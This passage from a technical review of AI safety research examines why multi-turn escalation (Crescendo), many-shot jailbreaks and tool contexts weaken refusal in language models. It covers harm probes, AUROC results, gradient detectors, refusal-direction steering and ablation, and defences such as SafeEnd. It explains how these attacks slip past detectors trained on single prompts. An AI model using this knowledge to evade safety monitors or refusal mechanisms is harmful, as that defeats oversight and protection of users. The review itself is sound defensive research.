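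To interpret the activations, they trained a probe for each model, a small neural network that labels each token as coming from the circuit breaker set or the retain set. They trained the probes on 2,400 single-turn exchanges from each set, using activations from the last layer of the original model and from layer 20 of the hardened one, where training had inserted the circuit breakers. The probes were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate on held-out tokens.

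In both models, the share of the answer's tokens that the probe labelled harmful tended to fall as the researchers restored more of the conversation. Adding just one turn before the last usually produced the sharpest drop. The exception was the conversation about converting a firearm, which may lie outside the kinds of harm in the training data. With the full conversation restored, the answers looked more like the benign examples than the harmful ones.

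A second experiment changed what came before the answer in other ways:

| What precedes the final answer | Share of answer tokens labelled harmful |
|---|---|
| The full Crescendo conversation | Low |
| The same conversation pasted into one user message | Nearly identical |
| The full conversation, with attention from the final answer to the model's earlier answers blocked | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
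| The harmful goal as a direct request | Consistently much higher |

Pasting the conversation into a single user message removes the markers that show which text the model wrote, yet this made almost no difference. That is surprising, because Crescendo seems to exploit the model's own earlier commitments, as in the foot-in-the-door effect. The pasted version also usually still drew a harmful answer. In these five conversations, the content of the earlier text appears to matter much more than who wrote it.

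Blocking attention to the earlier answers gave a mixed result. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this to mean that the user's messages account for most of the effect in some conversations. The block may also be incomplete because, as they describe it, it cuts the direct link between the earlier answers and the final one, but later user messages could still carry some of the same information.

One possible explanation is that each Crescendo prompt lacks explicit harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a "benign" region and it complies. By the last turn, the model has what it needs to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as benign.

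### How far to trust the probes

The accuracy figures of 99.7% and 99.9% probably overstate how well harm would be recognised in an entirely new answer. The data were split by token, so tokens from the same answer could appear in both the training and test sets.

Zou and colleagues provide better evidence that this kind of probe works. They trained one of the same size on the same kind of data and used it to stop Llama-3 whenever it flagged a token in the model's answer. With the threshold set to keep false alarms low, the average success rate across plain requests and four single-turn attacks fell from 32.6% to 6.8%. The probe can therefore detect harmful answers to attacks it was not trained on, which makes its failure on Crescendo more interesting.

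It is less clear what the probe detects. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may detect some other difference between the training data and Crescendo conversations. The benign examples come largely from instructional chats, so the probe might respond to the feel of an informative discussion. The wording of the final answer can't explain the result, because the probe classifies the same words as harmful after a direct request. But the direct request is much shorter than the conversation it replaces. Adding several harmless turns before the direct request would test whether extra context alone lowers the probe's reading.

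The study also covers only five conversations, all successful attacks, on one model and its hardened version. It has no failed attacks for comparison, so it can't show that a more benign reading makes success more likely.

### Harmful conversations that become easier to tell apart

Husieva and Alvarez used a broader sample. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, in which several AI agents cooperate to plan and carry out an attack. They made 20 attempts at each goal, with up to ten turns per attempt. They also generated benign conversations for comparison.

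Following Zhao and colleagues, they read the input side of the conversation, at the last token of the attacker's message and at the end-of-turn marker after it. They computed four directions:

| Direction | Difference between means | Position |
|---|---|---|
| v_inst | Harmful and benign goals, each as a single prompt | Last token of the message |
| v_ctrl | The same goals, each after several harmless filler turns | Last token of the message |
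| v_final | Final turns of attack conversations and benign conversations | Last token of the message |
| v_post | Final turns of successful attacks and failed attacks | End-of-turn marker |

The first direction is the harmfulness direction learned from single prompts. The second controls for conversation length, which the response-token study did not do. The third comes from real multi-turn attacks, and the fourth is meant as a proxy for refusal.

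They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen benign one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. To see where the signal came from, they compared four versions of the context: the full conversation, the current message alone, the bare goal after harmless filler, and the whole conversation compressed into one user message.

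AUROC rose from the early turns to the late ones, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack and along v_final. It was highest in the middle and late layers. Separation was best with the full conversation and generally worse without the history, so the signal does not come only from the latest message. The single-prompt direction v_inst and the filler-turn direction v_ctrl were less consistent across layers than v_final.

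The directions also differed between attacks, with only low to moderate cosine similarity, and the X-Teaming direction was nearly orthogonal to the others. A direction from one attack could still partly separate harmful from benign conversations in another, but there may be no single multi-turn harmfulness direction that a defence could extract once and reuse.

Husieva and Alvarez also found only weak similarity between the harmfulness directions and v_post. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness, and that harmfulness and refusal remain partly distinct throughout the conversation.

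### What the rising separation can and can't show

Husieva and Alvarez note that later messages in an attack are often more explicit. That alone could make harmful and benign conversations easier to separate. Their training goals come in harmful and benign pairs on the same topic, but their test goals do not. The benign test goals include finding the entry fees for the Grand Canyon and learning how to cook a turkey. A direction could therefore also separate the test conversations better over time by topic, as one gets further into cooking turkey and another into smuggling.

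The other difficulty is that v_post tracks the attack's outcome rather than refusal. A conversation counts as successful if its final answer scores at least 0.5 on a harmfulness rubric, so a failed attack may end in a refusal, a vague answer or a useless one. The paper also doesn't compare the conversations with a refusal direction taken from single prompts. We therefore can't infer from the weak similarity how the usual steering direction behaves over the turns.

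The weak similarity between v_post and the harmfulness direction does bear on the other part of the argument, though. Successful and failed attacks both pursue harmful goals, so subtracting one average from the other removes most of what they share. If attacks succeeded mainly by lowering the harm signal, the successful ones should still sit lower along the harmfulness direction, and v_post should point clearly away from it. The weak similarity gives little sign of that. But the two directions come from different token positions, which can reduce their similarity for unrelated reasons, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

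### Whether token position explains the disagreement

The two papers may have reached different results because they examined different tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at tokens in the model's answer, while Husieva and Alvarez looked at those at the end of the user's message. Both results could be right if a model represents the request as harmful and then represents its own answer as benign.

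This is possible, but the evidence from single-prompt attacks suggests otherwise. Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal in both the prompt and the response. For the prompt, they used the two directions and token positions from Zhao and colleagues. For the response, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens and compared harmful, benign and refusing answers. They got the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction, since the model would otherwise have refused.

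They then tested three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attack | Harm signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Both signals in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (a persona that ignores rules) | High | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR (repeated rewording) | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack (a request disguised as code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker, but distinct from benign answers |

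For PAIR and CodeAttack, the harm signal was missing from the prompt and appeared once the model was writing the harmful answer. If escalation followed the same pattern, the answer should look more harmful than the prompt. The token-position explanation holds only if the prompt looks more harmful than the answer.

These attacks are not escalations, and the measurements also differ. Chua and colleagues plotted each type of attack at the response token where its signal peaked, while Bullwinkel and colleagues counted the share of all answer tokens that looked harmful. An answer with a few strongly harmful tokens could score high on the first measure and low on the second. CodeAttack left only a modest signal on both sides. Still, the harm signal does not normally disappear between the prompt and the response.

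### A fixed boundary and a moving comparison

A better explanation is that the papers measured different things. The Crescendo probes use a fixed boundary that comes from single-turn exchanges. AUROC measures only how often attacks rank above benign conversations at the same stage, without a fixed boundary.

As an attack escalates over several turns, its harm signal can become easier to distinguish from that of a harmless conversation while staying weaker than the signal from a direct harmful request. Suppose direct harmful requests score 10 on a harm scale and harmless ones score 0, so a detector's boundary is set at 5. Early in a set of conversations, the attacks and the benign chats all score between 0 and 3. By the last turn, the attacks all score 4 and the benign chats all score 0. The scores now separate the two groups perfectly, when at first they did no better than chance, but the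 detector still labels every attack benign because 4 is below its boundary.

Husieva and Alvarez also got their best results from v_final, which they fitted to multi-turn attacks. A direction fitted to conversations can still detect harm after a single-prompt detector no longer does. They conclude that harmfulness in these conversations is often misaligned with directions from single prompts. The two papers agree on the practical point that a detector built from single prompts may not work after an escalation.

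Pasting the conversation into one user message barely changed the probe readings on the answer, but the same change generally lowered AUROC at the end of the user's message. The probe readings on the answer were already low, so they could not have fallen much, but they could easily have risen and did not. Perhaps the boundaries between turns help organise information while the model reads the conversation, and matter less once it is writing an answer. Neither paper tests this by taking both measurements on the same conversations.

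### A gradient signal that ranks Crescendo below ordinary chat

A third kind of measurement makes the picture less tidy. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested GradSafe, a detector that uses gradients instead of activations. It pairs the user's text with a compliant opening, "Sure", and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. For harmful single prompts, these changes tend to point the same way. The detector's score is therefore a cosine similarity:

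S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

Here g(x) is the gradient for the text x, restricted to the weights that best separate safe from unsafe prompts, and g_unsafe is the average gradient over a set of unsafe single prompts.

To apply this to dialogue, they scored every run of one, two, three or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They also scored all the user messages joined together. The detector never saw the model's replies. Their attacks were 537 conversations written by people and 149 successful automated Crescendo conversations, and their benign set was 2,000 real chats from WildChat, a collection of user logs. The table gives AUROC:

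| Model and attacks | One message at a time | Three at a time | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, human-written | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.738 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, successful Crescendo | 0.502 | 0.305 | 0.316 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, human-written | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.591 |

On Llama, more context made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since each harmless message pulls the combined gradient away from the unsafe reference. Dilution can't fully explain the results, because joining all the messages slightly improved detection on Qwen, though every setting was close to chance.

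Crescendo scores below 0.5 mean that the attacks looked safer than ordinary conversations. Crescendo's messages tend to be polite and formal, while real users often write about sensitive subjects in blunt or emotional language. This fits the idea that escalation keeps each prompt looking benign.

This result seems to contradict the strong separation that Husieva and Alvarez found for Crescendo on the same Llama model. One likely reason is the missing replies, since much of the harmful content in Crescendo first appears in the replies. Another likely reason is the choice of benign conversations. When Sheta and colleagues replaced WildChat with synthetic chats about topics such as cooking and travel, the three-message AUROC for human-written attacks rose from 0.761 to 0.984. Husieva and Alvarez also used synthetic benign test conversations, mostly about mundane topics, so their separation might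 shrink considerably on real traffic.

Refitting the gradient detector's reference to conversations did not improve its score in a small pilot with 20 attacks and 20 benign chats. The multi-turn reference scored 0.751 and the original 0.781. The sample is too small to show that the new reference was worse, but there is no sign of the advantage that v_final had.

The detector's threshold also transferred poorly. A threshold chosen on the synthetic chats flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. Steering only when a detector fires, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed, would face the same problem. A badly chosen threshold would keep the steering on nearly all the time, and a detector using this signal would still miss many Crescendo attacks.

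### What each account predicts for adding the refusal direction

If Bullwinkel and colleagues are right that the harm signal fades, the model treats the attack much like a harmless conversation. Adding the refusal direction should then still work, because it supplies the refusal signal directly, without relying on the harm signal. But it should take about the same dose as making the model refuse a harmless conversation, so the intervention would not be very selective.

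If Husieva and Alvarez are right that the harm signal survives without leading to refusal, adding the refusal direction should again restore refusal, this time by replacing the missing link between the signal and refusal. If the surviving signal still pushes the model slightly towards refusal, it should take less of the refusal direction to make the model refuse an attack than a harmless conversation. Even if it doesn't, a trigger fitted to multi-turn data could use the signal to turn steering on.

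Both accounts therefore predict that refusal returns at a large enough dose, and a successful steering test would not choose between them. Other interventions might:

| Intervention at the last turn | If the harm signal has faded | If it survives but does not lead to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Add the refusal direction | Refusal returns, with poor selectivity | Refusal returns, possibly with better selectivity |
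| Add the harmfulness direction | Refusal returns | Little changes |
| Train the model to link harm to refusal | Little changes | Refusal returns |

The second row needs a model such as Llama-3, in which the harmfulness direction reliably causes refusal on single prompts. The third row describes the method of Chua and colleagues, which fine-tunes the model so that harmful inputs activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions, in the prompt and in the response. On Llama-3.1-8B it cut PAIR's success rate from 47.0% to 6.0%, but CodeAttack's only from 35.0% to 29.0%. They attribute the difference to CodeAttack prompts having no harm signal for the training to strengthen. They did not test Crescendo. A large drop in Crescendo's success rate would suggest that the harm signal survives escalation, and a small drop would suggest that Crescendo, like CodeAttack, lacks one.

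If steering with the refusal direction failed to stop multi-turn attacks even at strengths that made the model refuse harmless conversations, that would be evidence against both accounts. The cause would then probably lie downstream of the refusal direction.

The evidence so far is only correlational. Husieva and Alvarez say this about their own results, and it applies equally to the probe readings. Bullwinkel and colleagues did intervene by blocking attention to earlier answers, but they measured the effect on the probe readings, not whether it made the model refuse.

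Lowet and Kurzeja's steering result, where the refusal direction stopped most PAIR attacks but few Crescendo ones, fits the fading-signal account fairly well. They chose a dose that kept false refusals at an acceptable level. If a Crescendo conversation looks harmless to the model, a dose that lets harmless requests through will mostly let the attack through too. PAIR may be easier to stop because, at least on Llama, its successful prompts already activate the refusal direction, so a small increase could be enough to trigger refusal. But the result also fits a harm signal that survives but no longer influences refusal, and Crescendo's retries account for some of the gap. Telling these explanations apart would require raising the dose step by step on replayed escalations and on harmless conversations of the same length and topic, then comparing the doses at which the model starts to refuse.

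## Activation drift in many-shot prompts and attempts to reverse it

Researchers can more easily see what weakens refusal in a many-shot attack than in an escalation, because they can keep the final request fixed and vary only the number of examples before it. If the examples gradually push the activations away from refusal, adding the refusal direction might push them back.

### How compliance depends on the examples

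The power law that Anil and colleagues found in 2024 also held for models other than Claude 2.0. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the harmful behaviour. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer. Swapping or translating the user and assistant labels shifted the power-law curve but changed its slope little.

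Even training a model to respond harmlessly to this attack did not protect it at every prompt length. Changing the prompt worked better. Schaeffer, a co-author, reports that it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested newer open models on 1,404 harmful requests, with 4 to 128 examples in the prompt. They counted an answer as compliance if a classifier did not label it a refusal. Compliance generally rose with the proportion of harmful examples on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. It stayed low throughout on GPT-OSS-20B, so at least one current model resists the attack at these lengths.

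They also mixed in benign examples, in which the assistant answers an ordinary question, and fitted this model to the results:

log-odds of compliance = b₀ + b₁ log(H + 1) + b₂ log(B + 1)

Here H is the number of harmful examples and B is the number of benign ones. The coefficient b₂ was −0.178 for Llama and −0.201 for Gemma. With natural logarithms, adding 31 benign examples therefore cuts the odds of compliance roughly in half for both models. Benign examples had no clear effect on OLMo and very slightly raised compliance on GPT-OSS.

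So on Llama and Gemma, the attack depends on the content of the examples, not just on the prompt's length or on showing that the assistant always complies. The order of the examples also matters, since Dai and Patel found a strong recency bias, meaning later examples have more influence.

### Drift across a boundary learned from single prompts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied how the examples in a many-shot prompt affect activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first collected activations for harmful and benign prompts without examples, then fitted two axes to these activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Harmful and benign prompts fell in different regions of the resulting plane.

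Next, they put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a harmful request and plotted the activation at its last token. With one example, the points clustered on the harmful side. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, the clusters moved progressively closer to the benign side, and with 16 the cluster lay entirely on the benign side. The pattern was the same in both models.

This is fairly good evidence that harmful examples make a request look more like a benign prompt along these two axes, though the plot can't show movement in any other direction. There is also no comparison with benign examples, so part of the drift could come from any long dialogue before the request. Dai and Patel's results make that a less likely explanation for Llama's compliance, but they did not measure activations.

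Crossing to the benign side also does not guarantee a harmful answer. In the main results, attacks with 32 examples succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen, according to Llama Guard 3. The paper's text on longer prompts gives the same success rates at different example counts: Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 examples, and Qwen rises from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% at 256. By either account, many attacks failed with at least twice as many examples as it took to move the whole cluster to the benign side. Some of these failures may be useless answers rather than refusals, but position in the plane is not enough to predict what the model will do.

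### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing it to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on harmful question-and-answer pairs would change its weights and make harmful answers more likely. They argue that including the same pairs in a prompt has a similar effect on the activations without changing the stored weights. Earlier theoretical work supports part of this argument by showing that the effect of context on a transformer block can be written as a small temporary change to the weights of its feed-forward network.

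For a request with activation z, their approximation of the drift is

Δz ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ (∇z)(∇Lᵢ)

where N is the number of examples, Lᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th harmful answer, and η is an effective learning rate. Each gradient is taken with respect to the weights. The term for each example is the change in z that a small training step on that example would cause.

The formula doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger. It averages N terms, so if the examples all push in about the same direction, the result stays about the same size however many there are. The drift grows only if η grows with N, and the derivation gives no reason why it should. Chen and colleagues also don't fine-tune a model on the examples to check whether its activations move in the same direction. The account is a plausible interpretation of the drift, but the experiments don't test it directly.

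### One safe example after the request

The proposed defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange to the end of the prompt, after the attacker's request. In that exchange, a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines. On HarmBench, SafeEnd cut the many-shot attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen. The rate stayed at or below about 4% on both models as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256.

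The position of the safe example made a very large difference on Llama:

| Position of the safe example | Many-shot success | Crescendo success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Among them | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Another defence, which inserts ten safe examples into the prompt, lowered the many-shot rate only to 55.0%.

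SafeEnd changes the text of the prompt rather than intervening on activations. Chen and colleagues measure activations only in the undefended model, not with the safe example in place. Their results therefore show that SafeEnd restores safe behaviour, but not that it does so by reversing the drift.

SafeEnd can't reverse the drift at the request itself, because it places the safe example after the request. In models like Llama and Qwen, attention reaches only earlier tokens, so later text can't change the request's activations. SafeEnd must work at later positions, where the model processes the safe example and begins its answer. This conflicts with the paper's claim that the safe example moves the request's representation back to the safe region.

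A safe example at the end might restore a refusal signal there, or the model might imitate the most recent reply it has seen. Imitation fits the recency bias that Dai and Patel found, and explains why one safe example at the end does more than ten elsewhere. It also fits the flat results from 32 to 256 harmful examples. If every example pushed the activations by a similar amount, one safe example should matter less as the number of harmful ones grew. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that a refusal pushes the activations unusually strongly because safety training concentrates refusals in a small region, but they don't measure this push.

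SafeEnd is unlikely to work by making the model refuse everything. On Llama, false refusals on XSTest rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, and the GSM8K math score fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. The model still answers an ordinary question when an unrelated refusal follows it. However, these tests use ordinary prompts, and a harmless request placed after dozens of harmful examples would better test whether the model refuses selectively.

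### What an addition would have to undo

A toy example with invented numbers shows what activation addition might do against this kind of drift. Suppose a harmful request on its own has a projection of 10 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses only while the projection is above 6. Each harmful example subtracts 0.5, so after n examples the projection is

p = 10 − 0.5n

After 8 examples, the projection falls to 6, the threshold at which the model stops refusing. After 16 examples, it is 2. Adding 4 brings it back to the threshold, and adding more than 4 makes the model refuse again.

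But an attacker can use more examples. A fixed addition of 4 only moves the point of failure from 8 examples to 16, and at 32 examples the model needs an addition of 12. If harmless requests have a projection of 0, any addition above 6 will make the model refuse them too, so from 20 examples onwards the addition can't restore refusal of the attack without also making the model refuse harmless requests.

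This assumes that refusal depends only on p. Suppose each example also adds 0.5 along a second direction, at right angles to the first, which makes the model more likely to comply. Call the total movement along this second direction q, and suppose the model refuses only while p − q is above 6. At 16 examples, p is 2 and q is 8. Adding 4 along the refusal direction raises p to 6, as before, but p − q is only −2, so the model still complies. A researcher who measured only p would wrongly conclude that the addition had reversed the drift.

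In this version, a larger addition still works because the two components offset each other. At 16 examples, any addition above 12 is enough. If movement along the second direction instead stopped later layers from using the refusal signal, no addition along the refusal direction would work.

The equal steps in the toy example may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe the drift as near-linear, but they report only the order of the clusters, not the distances between them. Anil and colleagues' power law and Dai and Patel's logarithmic fit suggest that each further example has a smaller effect than the one before. If the projection is instead 10 with one example and falls by 4/3 each time the number of examples doubles, it still reaches 6 at 8 examples but declines much more slowly after that.

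The table shows how much the researcher would have to add along the refusal direction to bring the model back to the threshold in each invented case:

| Harmful examples | Equal steps | Equal steps, plus the second direction | Equal steps per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 12 | 28 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 124 | 252 | 6.7 |

If the drift slows down as in the last column, a moderate addition could work against quite long attacks. If the drift grows in equal steps, the addition would soon have to be large enough to probably damage the model. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from the drift plots, but could by measuring the smallest addition that restores refusal at each prompt length.

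*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) attributes the success of jailbreaks to varied features of the prompt, not to a single universal direction. Its interventions based on non-linear probes also changed compliance more, and more reliably, than those based on linear probes. If many-shot attacks work similarly, restoring one linear component may repair only part of what they change.

### Amplifying refusal against a few-shot template

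The nearest test of an intervention on activations comes from Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*. They work only at the last layer and start from the formula for directional ablation with an adjustable strength s:

h′ = h − s(u·h)u

Here u is a unit-length refusal direction found using 256 harmful and 256 harmless single prompts. Ordinary ablation sets s = 1, while a negative s amplifies the component along u. Setting s = −3 makes that component four times as large.

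On some models, amplifying the standard refusal direction ruins the text. Activations at the last layer share a large common component, and on Gemma-2-9B the refusal direction overlaps with it (cosine similarity 0.47), so amplification affects ordinary text as well as harmful requests. With the standard direction, 31% of outputs collapsed into repetition at s = −1, and all of them did at s = −2. Dang and Ngo correct this by subtracting the part of the refusal direction that lies along the average benign activation. With the corrected direction, no outputs collapsed at s = −2 and 6% did at s = −3.

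They tested this on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each placed in four jailbreak templates. One template is called "few-shot-compliance". The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Strength | Average attack success | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.8% | 16.0% | 36.0% |
| −1.5 | 21.2% | 26.8% | 48.0% |
| −2 | 18.5% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
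| −3 | 14.1% | 35.3% | 63.0% |

Attack success differed greatly between templates, which the averages don't show. At strengths from −1.5 to −3, it was between 0% and 16% for the few-shot template and two others, but between 54% and 69% for a persona template called "evil-confidant".

The few-shot result looks encouraging, but the few-shot template may have been a weak attack even without steering. The paper does not give each template's unsteered success rate, but the four rates average 34.8%. Even if evil-confidant succeeded every time, the other three must have averaged at least 13%. If steering did not make evil-confidant more successful, its unsteered rate was at least 69% and the other three averaged no more than about 23%.

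Dang and Ngo also do not give the template's wording or number of examples. Its name suggests a small number, so they did not test a many-shot attack, which needed far more than a few examples to work on Claude 2.0.

The method is also a limited guide to many-shot attacks because it changes activations only after the last layer. It can't affect how the model processes the examples or undo the changes they cause in earlier layers. Dang and Ngo prove that an edit at this point is equivalent to raising or lowering the scores of particular next tokens, so it can push the model towards the opening words of a refusal.

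It also multiplies the refusal component. In the toy example, the projection is 2 at 16 examples, and multiplying it by four gives 8, enough to restore refusal. At 20 examples the projection is 0, so amplification does nothing. At 32 examples it is −6, and amplification makes it −24, pushing the model further towards compliance. If a long attack moves activations all the way to the benign side, as in Chen and colleagues' plots, there may be little refusal signal left to amplify. Ordinary activation addition does not have this problem because it adds a fixed amount, whatever the projection is.

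Dang and Ngo's measurements also suggest that jailbreaks do more than lower the refusal signal. They compared the activation shifts caused by eight templates, including the four in the test. All eight reduced the projection along the refusal direction, but the average pairwise cosine similarity between the shifts was only about 0.3. If each shift consisted of a component shared by all the templates and a unique component at right angles to all the others, the shared component would account for only about 30% of the shift's squared length. The other 70% may be irrelevant to refusal, but it is large enough to include something like the second direction in the toy example.

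Another way to reverse the drift would be to remove the attack's direction. Dang and Ngo tried this, using the average difference in activations between harmful requests with and without a jailbreak template, but it backfired. The jailbreak direction pointed largely opposite to the refusal direction on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with cosine similarities of −0.72 and −0.82, and more weakly so on Llama-3.1-8B. Ablation removes the component along a direction regardless of its sign, so removing the jailbreak direction also removes much of the refusal signal. On Qwen, a strong version of the intervention cut refusal of plain harmful requests from 91% to 3%.

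None of these studies adds the refusal direction to a prompt with dozens or hundreds of harmful examples. Lowet and Kurzeja's test with the book about horses comes closest, but it varied only the prompt's length and included no examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

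## Ablating the refusal direction outside single-prompt chat

No known published study ablates the single-prompt refusal direction in conversations where the model still refuses after escalation or many harmful examples. The closest result in Arditi and colleagues' original paper is that ablation worked much less well on Llama-2 with its default system prompt.

The remaining evidence comes from analogous studies. Some ablate a refusal direction in a different setting or on different kinds of refusal, and others only measure refusal over extra turns.

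### Refusing to act instead of refusing to answer

A model with tools can carry out a request by issuing a command, such as one to send an email or delete a file. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests both in ordinary chat and with tools available. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents.

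Giving the models tools and instructions to use them lowered refusal rates by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, while Gemma-4-12B's fell only from 93.5% to 78.0%. Much of the drop occurred when the tools were merely visible, even if the instructions told the model to answer in plain English. A system prompt that described the model as an agent but gave it no tools had no consistent effect.

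Part of the gap may come from differences in scoring. A classifier judged the chat answers, while a tool response counted as compliance if the model called the function the harmful task required. But the differences between the tool conditions suggest context weakens refusal even when the request stays the same.

The activations still carried information about harm, since a harm direction learned from the chat requests separated harmful from benign tool requests with an AUROC between 0.758 and 0.913. But most models needed a much stronger harm signal to refuse with tools than in chat, where a fairly weak signal was enough. This resembles Husieva and Alvarez's account of escalation, in which harm remains detectable but has less effect on refusal.

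The harm signal also seems to come from partly different neurons in the two settings. For each setting, Rodríguez and colleagues selected the neurons that contributed more to the signal there than in the other setting, and replaced their activity with its average on benign requests. When the selected sets were large enough, this lowered the signal in that setting more than replacing the other setting's neurons did, in all seven models without a mixture-of-experts design. The same experiment with attention heads gave inconsistent results. Both experiments measured the harm signal rather than refusal, so they can't show that refusal itself is produced differently in the two settings.

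### A direction for both settings

Rodríguez and colleagues define the refusal direction differently from Arditi and colleagues. They use only harmful requests, and compare those the model refused with those it complied with. For the tool setting, the direction is

r_tool = (mean of h on refused tool requests) − (mean of h on tool requests the model complied with)

where h is the activation just before the model writes its first token. They then scale the result to length one.

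They also wanted a direction that did not favour either setting. Simply pooling the chat and tool requests would not work, because most refusals come from chat and most compliance comes from tool use. The difference between the averages would then partly capture the difference between chatting and using tools. To avoid this, they first subtract the setting's own average from each activation:

h̃ = h − (mean of h over all requests in that setting)

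They then pool both settings and take the difference between refused and complied requests as before. This gives the channel-neutral direction.

It may be less neutral than its name suggests. Six of the eight models refused almost every harmful request in chat, so nearly all their examples of compliance still come from the tool setting. For the same reason, the researchers could estimate a refusal direction from chat alone for only two models. The main ablation results therefore don't test the usual single-prompt chat direction.

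### Tool refusals break first

The researchers removed each direction at increasing doses and recorded the smallest dose at which refusal failed. They compared only requests that the model had refused in both settings without intervention. They ignored doses high enough to stop the model from carrying out benign tasks, since a lost refusal could then reflect general damage.

With either the neutral or the tool direction, tool refusals failed at a lower dose than chat refusals in every model where both failed measurably. The tool refusal failed first on the large majority of matched requests, and chat refusals often persisted at every usable dose. The experiment excluded Llama-3.1-8B because it refused too few tool requests to begin with.

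Rodríguez and colleagues call this only "suggestive evidence" that tool refusals are more fragile, because a direction may target one setting more precisely than the other. The tool direction is more selective for tool use, so we would expect it to remove tool refusals more easily.

Even a perfectly neutral direction could give this result if both settings use the same mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request has a projection of 10 along the refusal direction in both settings. In chat the model refuses whenever the projection is above 2, but with tools it refuses only above 6. Halving the component lowers the projection to 5, which ends the tool refusal but not the chat refusal. Removing the whole component would end both, because both refusals depend entirely on the same direction.

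This explanation fits the higher refusal threshold that the researchers found for tool requests. A low breaking dose therefore shows that a refusal has little margin, but is weaker evidence of which components produce it. Earlier turns in an escalation could also bring the model close to complying, so that a small dose might end a late refusal even if that refusal worked through the same mechanism as on a single prompt.

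Other mechanisms could explain the chat refusals that remained after ablation, but the direction was derived largely from tool requests, so it may never have captured chat refusal well.

The researchers also attacked tool and chat refusals with optimised suffixes, which do not rely on a refusal direction, using the same search budget for both. In all seven models, the attack broke a larger share of tool refusals than chat refusals. It broke every tool refusal on both Llama-3.1-70B and Ministral-3-8B, but none of the chat refusals on the first and 92% on the second. Each model was tested on only 8 to 12 requests, and the attack had to aim for a different output in each setting. Still, the result makes it less likely that the ablation finding comes only from how the directions were built.

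### More turns without an escalation

An appendix to the same study compares refusal after one exchange with refusal over a longer task. In the longer task, the model could call a tool, read the result and continue until it finished or refused. The researchers counted how often the task ended in a refusal.

The two refusal rates differed by 6.3 points on average across the eight models. Four models refused more often in the longer version and four less often. Llama-3.1-8B changed the most, with its refusal rate rising from 7.5% to 31.6%. Without that model, the average difference was 3.8 points. The requests that the model refused were also fairly consistent between the two versions, with a correlation of 0.82.

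Rodríguez and colleagues do not treat this as a controlled comparison, because the prompts and tools differed as well as the number of turns. The comparison gives no sign that extra turns consistently weaken refusal. However, the model received the harmful task openly at the start, and no attacker pushed it further with each turn. The experiment did not include ablation during the longer tasks, so we don't know whether those refusals depended on the same direction.

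*ALTSTEER* measures the refusal signal after an extra turn more directly. The method steers the model only when its activations point towards refusal. It computes the cosine similarity between the activation at the last input token and a refusal direction at each layer, then turns steering on if the average across layers is above zero. Like the directions in the tool study, this one comes from comparing harmful requests that the model refused with those it answered.

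This gate opened almost as often when one harmless question and answer came before the harmful prompt. But the gate checks only whether the average similarity is positive. If one harmless turn reduced that average from 0.30 to 0.03, the gate would still open, even though the signal might be too weak to make the model refuse. One harmless turn is also much milder than an escalation. And because this is a measurement rather than an ablation, it can't show whether the model needs the signal to refuse on the second turn.

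### Refusals that a safety direction leaves behind

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as lacking information, being unable to process an audio file, or being asked about a childhood they never had. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied whether these refusals share one direction. They built 11 sets of prompts from four datasets and extracted a direction from each by comparing prompts the model should decline with benign ones.

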